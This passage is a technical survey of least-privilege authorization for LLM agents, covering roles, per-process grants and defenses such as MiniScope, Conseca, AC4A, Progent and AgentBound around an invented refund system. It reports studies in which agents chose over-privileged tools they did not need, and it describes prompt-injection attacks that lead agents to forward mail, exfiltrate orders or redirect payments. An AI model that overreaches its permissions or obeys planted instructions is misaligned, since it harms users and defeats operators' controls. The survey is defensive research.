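Some methods accept a few errors in exchange for fewer roles. *Bi-objective Optimization in Role Mining* points out that a common version of the problem doesn't distinguish between a permission wrongly granted and one wrongly removed. This is a problem in the refund example, where the front, researcher and finance roles get 14 of the 84 cells wrong, all by granting too much. Another design with three roles would give the planner, the records researcher and the approver exactly what they need, and the other three processes nothing.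 A method that simply counts errors would select this design because it gets only 4 cells wrong, even though intake could no longer publish a ticket and no customer would get a refund.

### How much existing authority is excess

Role mining also depends on the quality of the existing permissions. *Role Mining in the Presence of Noise* warns that these contain mistakes, and that fitting roles to the mistakes makes the problem worse. The cloud and GitHub figures in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* suggest that mining would copy many excess permissions, though both sets of figures should be interpreted with some care.

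The 1% figure for cloud identities is the share of their permissions that they used. The other 99% is probably not all excess, because some unused permissions may still be necessary, such as permission to restore a backup. The 99.8% figure for GitHub workflows is the share that had too much authority, and it doesn't measure the size of the excess. The refund system with three roles scores 100% on that measure, since even the planner has one permission it doesn't need. It would also score 100% with a single shared role, although the excess would be five times as large.

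Excess authority tends to persist because the people who have it rarely use most of it, so nothing goes wrong and nobody removes it. Agents, however, may use it. The same paper cites a test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios, in which six of them chose a more privileged tool than they needed in over 30% of cases. If that holds more widely, a role with excess authority is riskier for an agent than for an employee, even when there is no attacker.

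### Permissions that one role should not combine

Separation of duty limits what a role may contain, and the rule can be static or dynamic. Under a static rule, nobody may have both the role that initiates payments and the role that authorizes them, and an administrator can check this by reading the list of assignments. Under a dynamic rule, one person may have both roles but can't authorize a payment they initiated, so the system has to check who initiated each payment. Ferraiolo and Kuhn thought the static rule might be too rigid for some businesses and cost them more than the fraud it prevented. That objection is weaker for agents because starting a second process costs much less than hiring a second clerk.

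The usual form of the static rule does not catch the finance role. Mutual exclusion, as Sandhu and colleagues define it, stops one user from having two specified roles, and can also stop two specified roles from carrying the same permission. Neither version stops a single role from carrying two permissions that should be separate. The refund system therefore needs a constraint on the permissions themselves, so that no process can both publish and subscribe to `approvals`, whether through one role or several. The payment service needs a similar constraint, because if the finance role also carried permission to send money, the approver could pay refunds without the payer.

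Even with separate roles, two processes don't give the same protection as two people. Separation of duty deters fraud because two employees would have to conspire. Sandhu and colleagues warn that this safeguard fails if one person has two user identifiers, since that person can fill both roles. An approver and a payer that run on the same language model pose a similar problem. If the approver copies planted text from a proposal into its approval, the payer will read it too, and both might follow it without any conspiracy.

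Meta's Agents Rule of Two sets a similar limit. As *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* describes it, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session: exposure to untrusted input, access to sensitive data, and a way to communicate externally or change something. The agent in the GitHub leak had all three, since it read a stranger's issue, could open private repositories and could publish to a public one.

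The rule gives another reason to reject the researcher role. Besides their topics, the web researcher needs a tool that fetches web pages, and the records researcher needs access to the order database. If the role carried both, each researcher could read text written by strangers, look up customers' orders, and send those orders out by putting them in the address of a web page it requested. Separate roles prevent this because only the records researcher can read the orders, and it can't reach the web.

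The planner is a harder case. It reads customers' own words in `tickets` and order details in `notes.records`, so it has two of the properties even with only the permissions it needs. Whether it has the third depends on whether a proposal counts as a change. Arguably it doesn't, because no money moves until the approver accepts the proposal. But if the planner also had an email tool to ask customers for missing details, it would clearly have all three.

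Switching roles on and off doesn't solve this. Under conventional dynamic separation of duty, an agent could read the orders with one role, drop that role and then activate another that can reach the web, with the orders still in its context. The elastic least privilege proposal therefore counts a property against a session until the context is discarded, even if the agent has already given up the permission.

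### Whether roles suit agents at all

The classic examples of roles are jobs such as teller, nurse and pharmacist, which change little from year to year, but an agent's work may change with every request. *Authorization of Knowledge-base Agents in an Intent-based Management Function* (Abdelrazek, Karaçay and Orlić, 2025) raises this objection to roles for agents that manage mobile networks and share a store of facts about the network. Some of these agents, called grounding agents, keep the facts up to date. One might track users' devices, another the network's layout and a third its power consumption. A single grounding role would let each of them reach the others' data. Separate roles don't fully solve the problem, because nobody can list in advance every kind of data that a future agent might collect. The paper keeps the role as an initial limit, then narrows it according to the agent's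 current assignment and its relationship to particular pieces of data.

Microsoft took a more favorable view of roles in July 2026, recommending that agents keep them but that each role be designed around the smallest meaningful unit of work, such as creating a draft ticket, instead of around a team. It advises giving an agent that both investigates and fixes problems one role for reading and another for writing. According to Microsoft, broad roles usually come about because a team gives an agent a general "Reader" role for a first job that only involves reading. When the agent later has to fix what it finds, the team grants it something broader instead of redesigning the role. This account is plausible, but Microsoft gives no measurements of how well small roles work.

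An older precedent for this design comes from Ferraiolo and Kuhn, who observed that a bank teller and an accounting supervisor may need exactly the same access to the same files, although the teller records deposits and the supervisor makes corrections. They therefore attached roles to transactions, each of which combines a program with the data it may access. For an agent, the equivalent is permission to use a tool that performs one specific task, rather than general permission to write to a database.

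Small roles have their own drawback, because a process with several of them has all of their permissions combined. Each role may look reasonable on its own, but Microsoft warns that the real risk often comes from the combination. It advises companies to analyze each agent's total permissions as well as its individual roles.

The two positions are compatible because only some permissions are fixed. The refund system always uses its seven topics in the same way, so six small roles can grant exactly the access it needs. The objection from Abdelrazek and colleagues applies to the order database. Each ticket concerns only one order, but a role that lets the records researcher read orders covers all 20,000. Limiting access to the relevant order would require a separate role for each order, and the administrator would have to move the process to a different role for every ticket.

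## How grants for a single process are worked out

A per-process grant gives a single process only the permissions it needs. Someone has to identify those needs for every process and sometimes for every ticket. The information can come from the system's design, a record of what the process does, or a description of its task.

### Reading needs off the design

A designer starts with a data-flow diagram, which shows each process as a box and each flow of messages as an arrow. An arrow from a process to a topic becomes a publish permission, and an arrow from a topic to a process becomes a subscribe permission. The 14 permissions in the refund table come from such a diagram. The result is a fixed list that a colleague can review before the system runs.

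The list is only as accurate as the diagram, which shows what the designer expects the code to do. Designers also tend to choose a broad permission when the service offers one. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) examined the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to services such as Gmail, and found six that requested more access than their tools required. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permissions covering 50 Gmail methods (operations that programs can call), when 32 would have been enough. The extra access included changing and deleting emails, although the product advertised only reading. ChatGPT's Google Calendar connector requested 12 methods and needed 5.

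### Recording what a process does

A tool can instead record every permission the process uses while running under a permissive policy, then turn those observed runs into a grant that matches the real code. ROS 2, a software framework for robots, includes a tool that generates policies from a running system.

A recording misses whatever didn't happen while it ran. Suppose one refund in 500 requires the records researcher to open an archive of old orders. A recording of 300 tickets has a 0.998³⁰⁰ ≈ 55% chance of containing no such refund, in which case the resulting grant would leave out the archive. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 1,500 tickets. The recorder also can't distinguish proper from improper use. If planted text leads the web researcher to publish to `notes.records` during the recording, the tool adds that permission to the grant, and the attack will work from then on.

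Agents make both errors more likely. An agent in effect writes a new program for each task, as Christodorescu and colleagues put it, so each recorded run shows only one of many possible programs. SkillScope, a system that Zhou and Zhang survey, replays tasks to judge whether a reusable package of agent instructions and code does more than the task requires. They note that its results depend on the coverage of those replays.

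### Inferring needs from the task

A language model can read the task and propose a grant for it, so nobody has to anticipate the task. But most task descriptions leave a lot out. "Look into the complaint about order 1182" might require access to one order, or to the customer's whole history in case earlier complaints were false, so the model may propose too much access or too little. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* adds that a manipulated prompt can contain a request for a broader grant than the user intended.

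One defense is to set the grant before any untrusted text arrives, as *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) does for coding agents. Before the agent reads the repository or receives any tool output, a model predicts what the whole task will require. The surrounding software turns this prediction into a fixed upper limit on authority, from which sub-agents receive their share. Text planted in the repository can't influence the prediction, but the model also can't use helpful information from the repository, such as which files need changing.

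Conseca, which Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) present in *Contextual Agent Security*, applies the same idea to an assistant that handles files and email. The developer decides which context to trust, for example the user's address book and folder names but not the content of emails. A separate model receives only the request, the trusted context and the tools' documentation. For each operation, this model writes a rule that specifies whether the operation is allowed, a condition on its arguments and a reason that a person can read. If Alice asks for replies to urgent work emails, the policy might let the agent send mail only from Alice, only to addresses at her company and only with "urgent" in the subject line, and forbid deletion. Ordinary code then checks each action against these rules, so planted text can't override them.

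Tsai and Bagdasarian tried this on 20 tasks, five times each, with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model that is now several generations old.

| Policy | Tasks completed, of 20 (average) | Denied inappropriate actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | no |
| Fixed, allows everything except deletion | 12.2 | no |
| Fixed, forbids all changes | 0.0 | yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | yes |

The attack was a single email asking the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had asked the agent to do what urgent emails said. The table shows that a derived policy can be about as useful as a loose fixed one, but a single attack is weak evidence about security. Conseca's policies were sometimes too narrow. They blocked the agent from creating an empty summary file before writing to it. The tasks didn't strictly require this step, but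 the agent couldn't find another way to proceed.

The separate model also can't predict needs that depend on untrusted data. If Alice asks the agent to carry out the tasks in her manager's email, the model has to write the policy without reading that email. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Conseca assumes the model writing the policy is safe, and that a compromised planner could propose a series of actions that each look harmless but together achieve the attacker's goal.

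### How MiniScope selects permissions for a plan

MiniScope uses a conventional algorithm, rather than a model, to work out which permissions an agent's plan needs. The agent's model still writes the plan. MiniScope was built for a single agent working with a user's accounts, where each service groups its methods into OAuth scopes.

1. MiniScope reads each service's public documentation and records which scopes allow each method.
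2. It arranges the scopes in a hierarchy. If every method that scope *a* allows is also allowed by scope *b*, then *a* goes below *b*. It ignores the scopes' names, which can mislead. In Google Calendar, the scope for reading events sounds broader than the scope for reading public events, but allows fewer methods.
3. The user makes a request, and the agent submits a plan listing the calls it intends to make.
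4. A solver finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers every call, and MiniScope asks the user to approve any that the agent doesn't already have.
5. The agent receives a session token, which is of no use at the service itself. MiniScope intercepts each call, checks it against the approved scopes and, if it passes, forwards it with the user's real credential.

For the fourth step, let x_v be 1 if the grant includes scope v and 0 if it doesn't. The solver minimizes

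Σ cost(v) · x_v, subject to Σ x_v ≥ 1 for each call in the plan,

where the second sum covers the scopes that allow that call. By default, the cost of a scope is the number of methods it allows.

An invented order service shows why a solver might be useful. Its `status` scope lets a program read an order's status and price, its `delivery` scope covers the address and phone number, and its `summary` scope covers the status, the address and the last four digits of the customer's card number. A plan needs the status and the address. Choosing the smallest scope for each call gives `status` and `delivery`, which together expose four fields, but `summary` covers both calls and exposes only three. Such overlaps are common in practice. Google Calendar has 37 methods, and 24 of them can be reached by more than one route through the hierarchy.

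The checks stop an agent from doing more than its approved scopes allow. Suppose an email contains an instruction to delete the email after replying, and the agent adds the deletion to its plan. MiniScope then prompts the user to approve a scope that covers deletion, which should look odd to someone who only wanted to send a reply. MiniScope offers no protection if the planted instruction calls for another method in the same scope, or for the same method with a different recipient. It also counts methods without considering whose data they reach, so it treats two Google Calendar scopes as equivalent because they allow the same methods, even though one applies to public events and the other to events the user owns.

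### What the MiniScope evaluation measured

Zhu and colleagues had a language model write requests for ten real services, including Gmail, Slack, Dropbox and Zoom. Some requests needed one method, some needed several, and some involved three services. They compared MiniScope with an agent that had no checks, an agent that asked permission for each method, and LLMScope, in which a model chose the scopes for the plan.

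LLMScope matched the solver's choice 70–83% of the time with three commercial models from 2025 and 20–34% with two open ones. On average, its grants allowed between 1.03 and 2.19 times as many methods as the solver's. These figures use the solver's answer as the standard, so MiniScope is right by definition. They show that the models were poor at minimizing the solver's objective, especially for services with many overlapping scopes.

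MiniScope added little delay. For requests that involved several services, the agent took 4.91 seconds without checks, 5.23 with MiniScope and 20.50 with LLMScope, not counting the time users spent deciding. LLMScope also added about $0.063 to the cost of each request. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope asked for confirmation on 18–60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. When a language model played the user, MiniScope needed a quarter as many confirmations as asking about each method separately. The evaluation didn't measure how often attacks succeeded or how often real people approved a request they should have refused.

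It also took the plan as given. If an agent plans to use a more powerful tool than it needs, MiniScope finds the smallest grant for that plan, which may be much larger than the task requires.

### When no grant is the smallest

A solver that returns only one answer can also leave the user unaware of other options. In the invented order service, one option exposes the price and phone number, and the other exposes the card digits. Neither set of details includes the other, so which option is "least privilege" depends on which details the company most wants to protect.

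Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, measured how often this happens. Let M(s) be the operations that scope s allows. A grant F then allows

A(F) = ⋃ M(s), taken over every scope s in F.

A grant is sufficient for a task if it allows every operation in the task. A sufficient grant is minimal if no other sufficient grant allows a strictly smaller set of operations. On Microsoft Graph, the programming interface to Microsoft 365, about 30% of tasks had two or more minimal grants that allowed different operations, compared with 3.2% on Google's interfaces. Xu built the tasks by grouping related operations in the vendors' own tables, so these figures describe the vendors' permissions, not the work agents do.

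Reading information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, is one such task. The `bigquery` scope allows 286 methods, 144 of which change something. The `cloud-platform.read-only` scope allows 565 methods across many more services, but only 61 count as changes. Under its default cost, MiniScope would choose `bigquery` because it allows fewer methods, while an administrator worried about damage to data might prefer `cloud-platform.read-only`. Zhu and colleagues let developers change the cost. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant, which seems right, since that person is choosing which risk to accept.

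Xu's results also make it unclear how much the solver adds. In 23,448 artificial workflows on Google's interfaces, taking the narrowest option at each step led to the smallest grant for the whole workflow at least 98.8% of the time. Zhu and colleagues didn't include a step-by-step method among their baselines.

Newer models do better when they can choose a grant from a list. Six frontier models, offered minimal grants mixed with larger ones, chose a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. This test is easier than LLMScope's because the models didn't have to write the grant themselves. Even so, in 22.1% of decisions they chose a grant when another option was at least as safe on all four of Xu's measures of risk: the number of operations, the number of operations that change something, the number of services, and access to administrative functions.

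### How AC4A computes the permissions for each call

MiniScope's permissions distinguish reading from deleting but not order 1182 from order 1183, because access to both orders uses the same method. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) addresses this by attaching permissions to resources instead of methods.

Each application describes its resources as a tree. A calendar might have years at the top, then months, then days. A permission pairs a place in the tree with an action, such as reading June 2026, and permission for a month covers every day in it. The application also supplies a "permission function", which takes a call with its actual arguments and returns the permissions the call needs.

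Suppose an agent has permission to read events from January 2026 and requests all events from January 1 to February 15. The permission function returns those 46 days as the permission needed. AC4A subtracts what the agent already has, which leaves the first 15 days of February, and refuses the call because something remains. The user can see from the remainder exactly which permission is missing. If the function had rounded up to whole months, the agent would have needed permission for all of February. If it had wrongly returned only January, AC4A would have allowed the call and the agent would have seen the February events.

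For the refund system, the tree could be a simple list of orders. When the records researcher asks to read order 1182, the permission function returns "order 1182, read", and a grant for that order covers it. A request for order 1183 fails. Software can issue a grant like this for each ticket, so nobody has to create a separate role for each order.

AC4A computes which permissions a call needs, but not which ones the agent should have. Users can create permissions by hand or have a model draft them from a description or a plan. Sharma and Grossman leave open what makes a set of permissions good. They tested the system with two case studies, a game of tic-tac-toe and a flight booking that used Outlook Calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet. In the booking, AC4A blocked an agent allowed to read June's calendar from reading July's, and an agent allowed to search for flights couldn't book one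 until the user added permission for that flight. The case studies had no baselines or success rates, and Sharma and Grossman set up the permissions by hand and triggered the forbidden requests themselves. The results show that the checks work on real applications, but not how well users or models would choose the permissions.

AC4A can't yet compare amounts, so an application must list purchases under $200 as a separate kind of resource before a rule can allow them. The refund system would have the same problem if its rules limited the size of proposals.

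### Why narrow grants cost more

A narrow grant has to change whenever the process changes. Suppose a new version of intake handles the simplest complaints itself and publishes a proposal directly. Under the front role, it can do so at once because the role already includes the planner's permission to publish to `proposals`. With its own grant, intake fails until someone adds the permission. That failure is useful because somebody has to decide whether a process that reads strangers' complaints should be proposing refunds. The role's excess authority is convenient for developers, but an attacker could also use it.

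The descriptions that grants depend on need upkeep, which Sharma and Grossman consider AC4A's most serious practical limitation. Someone has to write the permission functions and update them when the application changes, and for websites they also have to map parts of each page to resources. The researchers made a working map for Outlook Calendar without Microsoft's help, but a redesign of the page could break it. An outdated map can block legitimate work or allow access that nobody intended.

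A single missing permission can also stop a whole task. If the planner loses its subscription to `notes.records`, the records researcher still does its job, but the planner waits for notes that never arrive and the customer gets no refund. In Conseca, a missing permission to create a file stopped whole tasks in the same way. For this reason, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that tests of least privilege should measure wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented. None of the three systems' evaluations measures all of these. Conseca's counts completed tasks, MiniScope's estimates the burden on users, and AC4A's does neither.

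Finally, every new process needs a new grant. If the company starts a new records researcher for each of 200 tickets a day, no administrator can write all the grants by hand, so software must issue them. A mistake in that software could give any process any permission.

### Using a role as the upper limit

A role can contain that mistake. The administrator decides what a kind of process may ever do, and the software that issues grants can only narrow it. If R is the set of permissions in the process's role and G is the set in its own grant, its effective permissions are

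E = R ∩ G.

The researcher role from the earlier example has permission to subscribe to `tasks.web` and `tasks.records` and to publish to `notes.web` and `notes.records`. The records researcher's own grant only allows it to subscribe to `tasks.records` and publish to `notes.records`. The intersection contains those two permissions, which are exactly what the records researcher needs.

If the software mistakenly adds permission to publish to `approvals`, the intersection still has two permissions, because the role doesn't include `approvals`. If it adds `notes.web` instead, the intersection has three, because the role allows it. If it leaves out `notes.records`, only one permission remains and the researcher can't deliver its findings. The role therefore limits which extra permissions can take effect, but it can't restore permissions missing from the grant.

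The arrangement is most useful for the order database. The role can allow the records researcher to read all 20,000 orders, while the grant for each ticket narrows this to one order. An administrator maintains one role that rarely changes, and a compromised researcher can read only one order at a time.

The two limits have to combine by intersection. According to Del Rosario and colleagues, a CrewAI developer can list tools for an agent and for a particular task, and the task's list replaces the agent's. This works like an intersection only if every tool on the task's list is also on the agent's. With replacement alone, a mistake in the task's list could give the agent a tool it was never meant to have. Del Rosario and colleagues propose checking each planned tool against the agent's role, which would catch that mistake.

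### When two processes can share a role

Two processes can safely share a role if they pass three checks.

Two processes that share a role should need nearly the same permissions. If they need the sets N₁ and N₂, sharing a role gives them |N₁ ∪ N₂| − |N₁ ∩ N₂| excess permissions in total, one for each permission that only one of them needs. This total is zero for two copies of the records researcher and four for the two kinds of researcher.

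Two processes that share a role should have similar exposure to untrusted text. Otherwise an attacker can take over the more exposed process and use permissions that only the other one needed. If the two processes have identical needs, sharing a role gives the attacker no extra permissions at first, but any permission the administrator later adds for the less exposed process will also apply to the more exposed one.

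Processes that work together should not have a forbidden combination of permissions between them, such as proposing and approving the same refund. Checking each role alone isn't enough, because processes with separate roles can still pass work to one another. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes checking at the design stage how the permissions of several agents combine, which can identify cases that need an approval step or a redesign.

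| Pair | Similar needs | Similar exposure | No forbidden combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of the records researcher | yes | yes | yes |
| Web researcher and records researcher | no | no | no, once their tools are included |
| Intake and planner | no | yes | yes |
| Approver and payer | no | yes | no |

Only the two copies pass. A less clear case is a senior records researcher that handles orders over $500 and also reads customers' payment histories. It has the same exposure as the ordinary researcher, and sharing a role would give the ordinary one just one permission it doesn't need. But with 50 ordinary copies, sharing would let 50 more processes read payment histories, so a separate role is probably worth the trouble. There is less reason to separate them if every copy also has its own grant, because an ordinary copy could then read those histories only if its grant included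 them by mistake.

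## How a default-deny policy is evaluated and enforced

Once an administrator has written the roles and grants, an enforcement point has to turn them into an answer for every request. Under default-deny, the procedure is short:

```
decide(request):
    principal = the identity that request.credential proves
    if there is no valid principal: refuse ("unknown sender")
    if the policy service does not answer: refuse ("policy unavailable")
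    matches = rules covering this principal, operation, resource and arguments
    if any rule in matches forbids the request: refuse ("forbidden")
    if any rule in matches allows the request: allow
    refuse ("no rule")
```

If the web researcher tries to publish to `approvals`, no rule covers the request, so the last line denies it. The enforcement point takes the sender's identity from the credential, so the web researcher can't get the approver's permissions by signing its message "approver".

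The procedure allows a request if any allow rule covers it. If the administrator puts a role's rules and a per-process grant's rules in one list, the process therefore gets the union of the two. When the role is meant to be the upper limit on the grant, the process should get the intersection instead, so the enforcement point has to run the procedure on each set of rules separately and allow the request only if both runs allow it.

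### When two rules disagree

The front role lets both intake and the planner publish to `proposals`. Suppose the administrator decides that intake shouldn't propose refunds, and adds a second rule:

1. Allow the front role to publish to `proposals`.
2. Forbid intake to publish to `proposals`.

When intake sends a proposal, both rules match. Under first-match, the enforcement point goes down the list and applies the first rule that covers the request, so it allows the proposal. Under deny-overrides, which the pseudocode uses, a matching forbid rule overrides any allow rule, so the enforcement point refuses the proposal. The administrator would have to put the exception at the top of the list to get the same result under first-match.

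First-match is more flexible because an administrator can allow the planner to publish to `proposals` and then forbid everyone else with a single general rule below it. Deny-overrides would apply that general rule to the planner too. But under deny-overrides the order of the rules doesn't matter and a new forbid rule can never widen access, so it is safer for a policy that several people edit. DDS, the messaging standard beneath ROS 2, uses first-match.

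### What one forgotten rule does

Fail-safe defaults make a forgotten rule easier to notice. In the refund system, they also leave fewer rules to forget, because default-deny needs 14 allow rules while default-allow needs 70 forbid rules.

The difference between default-deny and default-allow grows when the system changes. Suppose the company adds a topic called `limits`, on which a manager's program publishes the largest refund the approver may accept, and the administrator forgets to write a rule about the web researcher. Default-deny correctly keeps the web researcher off the topic, while default-allow lets it publish a limit of $40,000. SEAgent, the system in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, allows a call when no rule matches, and message brokers differ in their defaults.

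Default-deny is safe when an administrator forgets an allow rule, but not when they forget a deny rule. If the administrator had forgotten to forbid intake from publishing to `proposals`, the front role would still have allowed it, and no refused request would have revealed the mistake. Broad roles with exceptions therefore lose part of the benefit of default-deny, while narrow grants need few exceptions.

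### When the policy service doesn't answer

A default-deny system refuses a request both when no rule allows it and when the policy service is unavailable. The enforcement point should report which of the two occurred. If no rule allows the request, it will be refused every time until someone changes the policy, so a person can look into the missing rule. After an outage, the process can retry, because the same request may succeed a minute later.

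A system fails closed if it refuses requests during an outage and fails open if it allows them. If the refund system failed open, an attacker could disable every rule by overloading the policy service.

Failing closed reduces availability. A policy service that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If the rest of the refund system is equally reliable and fails independently, depending on the policy service nearly doubles the time without refunds, to about 86 minutes. The enforcement point can avoid most of this added downtime by keeping a local copy of the rules, but the copy may be out of date, so the operator has to decide how old it can get.

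A late refund does little harm, so the payer should fail closed. The choice is harder for a command like a robot's emergency stop, because refusing it could injure someone.

### Why the check sits outside the model

Telling the web researcher in its prompt never to publish to `approvals` doesn't remove its authority to do so, because the broker would still accept the message. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) makes this point about an incident in which the same failure could reach both a database and its recovery data. The possible damage depended on what the agent could do, which a warning in the prompt doesn't change.

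A second model that reviews each request is better than a warning, but it can also make mistakes and, unlike a fixed rule, may give different answers to the same request. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if a monitor correctly refuses unauthorized access 99% of the time, attackers can exploit the remaining 1%. With 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

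Models also use more authority than they need when nobody is attacking them. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 agents in 544 scenarios and found that six of them chose an unnecessarily powerful tool in over 30% of the scenarios. Each scenario has a task and six simulated tools, three with lower privileges and three with higher. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that each tool could complete the task alone. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager. Three tools do this through the normal personnel system, and the other three bypass it, for example by writing directly to the employee database.

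The lower-privilege tools return temporary errors, such as a failed connection, and the agent has five turns. Yang and colleagues count a choice as over-privileged if the agent uses a higher-privilege tool before trying all three lower-privilege ones. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did this in 64.9% of scenarios, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did it in fewer than 10%. Over-privileged choices became more common after failures. GPT-5.2 began with a higher-privilege tool five times, but switched to one 13 times after trying one lower-privilege tool and 35 times after trying two.

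These rates might not apply to real work, where tools fail less often. But the count leaves out agents that switched to a higher-privilege tool after trying each lower-privilege one once, even though a retry would have worked.

Yang and colleagues also tested two small models given extra training to refuse harmful requests. The rate fell from 68.8% to 62.5% for one and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% for the other. Training specifically for least privilege worked better, but Qwen3-8B's rate was still 27.0%.

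Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same scenarios on eight models. They tested an instruction to follow least privilege, a label on each tool showing how powerful it was, and both together. The labels reduced over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points. In the best configuration, the model completed 51.1% of scenarios without using a higher-privilege tool, up from 18.8%. In the remaining scenarios, it either used one or didn't finish. They conclude that labels take little effort to add and can supplement enforcement but can't replace it. In both studies, the agent had permission to use all six tools, so an enforcement point would have prevented the over-privileged choices only if the grant had left out the three powerful tools.

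### Checking every path, and checking again

The broker's check doesn't provide complete mediation on its own, because it covers messages between the six refund processes but not requests sent directly to the payment service. If the planner can connect to that service and finds a key in a configuration file, it can pay refunds without going through `approvals`. The shell in OpenCode's Plan mode was the same kind of gap.

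The check also has to happen at a level where the request's meaning is clear. Browser agents act through clicks and keystrokes, and it's hard to write a rule about clicks that separates a purchase from a harmless click. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, which checks the web requests that the clicks produce.

The service that holds the resource should then check again. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The policy records the recipient and content correctly, but the system turns it into a credential that permits sending any mail. The mail service accepts the credential as valid and would also deliver the summary to Bob. In general, they require that the credentials and checks allow only effects that the approved policy permits. The refund system would violate this requirement if the approver approved a $40 refund for order 1182 and the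 payer then used a token valid for any payment.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* treats tool servers as potentially hostile, since a server can use the full scope of any credential it holds. The paper therefore relies on the component that issues credentials and on the resource's own checks. If an attacker controls the tool server, a check in front of that server no longer helps, but the resource can still reject the request.

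### Progent: rules for tool calls

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts the enforcement point between an agent and its tools. Each rule in a policy allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments. For the payer, a rule could allow `pay` when the order is 1182 and the amount is at most $40, a limit that AC4A can't express directly. Progent applies forbid rules first and blocks any call that no rule covers. When it blocks a call, by default it sends the agent the reason and a prompt to continue the task another way.

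In Progent, an organization can add a general policy for all tasks. Progent checks it first and uses the task's own policy only if the general one neither allows nor forbids the call. The task's policy therefore can't override anything the general policy allows or forbids. To make a role the upper limit on a task's permissions, an administrator would have to forbid everything outside the role in the general policy, because allowing everything inside it would override narrower rules for the task.

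A language model writes the initial policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks listed in an email. At first the agent may only search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes adding the tools for reading mail and posting to Slack. A solver, a program that checks logical formulas, then compares the old and new policies. If the new policy allows any call the old one didn't, the change needs approval. Otherwise it takes effect at once. When another email tells the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger, Progent blocks the call to `send_email` because no rule allows it.

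Shi and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in the data agents read, mostly with GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

| Policy | Successful attacks on AgentDojo |
|---|---|
| None | 39.9% |
| Initial policy, never updated | 2.5% |
| Updated, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| Initial policy and every expansion reviewed by a person | 0% |

On a second benchmark, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it. With a simpler defense that removed whole tools without checking arguments, agents completed fewer tasks and more attacks succeeded. The 0% result depends on the assumption that the reviewer would never approve a malicious recipient.

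The tests left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent toward a different but legitimate hotel. Progent isn't designed to stop attacks that use only the calls a task needs or that change only the text of an answer. When it runs as a separate proxy, it also doesn't cover tools built into the agent. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* objects that planted text could lead the update mechanism to relax the policy. The solver helps prevent this only if someone reviews the policy expansions it finds.

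Shi and colleagues also tested Progent on a system with a coordinator and six specialist agents, where it blocked more than 95% of the attacks that had previously succeeded. They used one policy for the whole system, so all the agents had the same permissions, much as they would under a shared role. Progent can also enforce a separate policy for each agent.

### AgentBound: limits on the server process

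A check on tool calls doesn't cover what a tool does after it receives a call. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) describes a malicious Google Maps server that takes ordinary calls but sends its own requests to an attacker's address. These calls look the same as calls to a genuine server, so AgentBound restricts the server process instead.

In AgentBound, each MCP server comes with a manifest, a file listing the kinds of access it needs, such as reading files or connecting to the network. When the server starts, the user turns these into specific permissions, such as reading one folder and contacting one website. AgentBound runs the server in a container, an isolated environment that starts with no permissions, and adds only the approved ones. The container blocks everything else. If the agent requests a kind of access that the manifest doesn't list, AgentBound stops the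 run.

Bühler and colleagues tested 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. AgentBound stopped the attacks involving nine of them, although for one the result depended on the form of the attack. One of the five failures involved a clock server whose tool description contained an instruction for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers to another address. The transfers went through a second server that was permitted to make them, so neither process exceeded its permissions. A Progent rule that fixed the recipient could have refused the transfer.

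| Attack | Check on tool calls | Limits on the server process |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text makes the model call a tool the task doesn't need | Refuses | Allows, if the server stays within its permissions |
| A server secretly contacts an unapproved address | Has no effect | Refuses |
| A permitted payment goes to the wrong recipient | Refuses, if a rule fixes the recipient | Allows |
| A permitted message contains a false statement | Allows | Allows |

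AgentBound added less than a millisecond to each operation and a few hundred milliseconds when a server started. The evaluation didn't measure how many legitimate tasks agents completed, but errors in the manifests suggest what might break. For 48 servers, Bühler and colleagues compared manifests generated by a language model with ones written by people. The two sets agreed on 787 of 816 entries, but 20 of the 48 generated manifests had at least one error. Of the 29 errors, 23 were missing capabilities, each of which could block something the server needs to do.

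The paper also reports that the servers' developers judged 80.9% of manifests correct. This figure is less certain, because 74% of the 96 review requests went unanswered and it appears to be based on 21 verdicts.

### Finding missing grants

A denial log helps an administrator find permissions missing from a new policy. Each entry should include the time, process, operation, resource, arguments and reason. If the administrator forgot to let the planner subscribe to `notes.records`, the log will show a refusal for something the planner needs. If planted text leads the web researcher to try publishing to `approvals`, that refusal will be logged with the same reason, "no rule", even though the request has nothing to do with the web researcher's job. An administrator who automatically allowed every logged request would grant both permissions.

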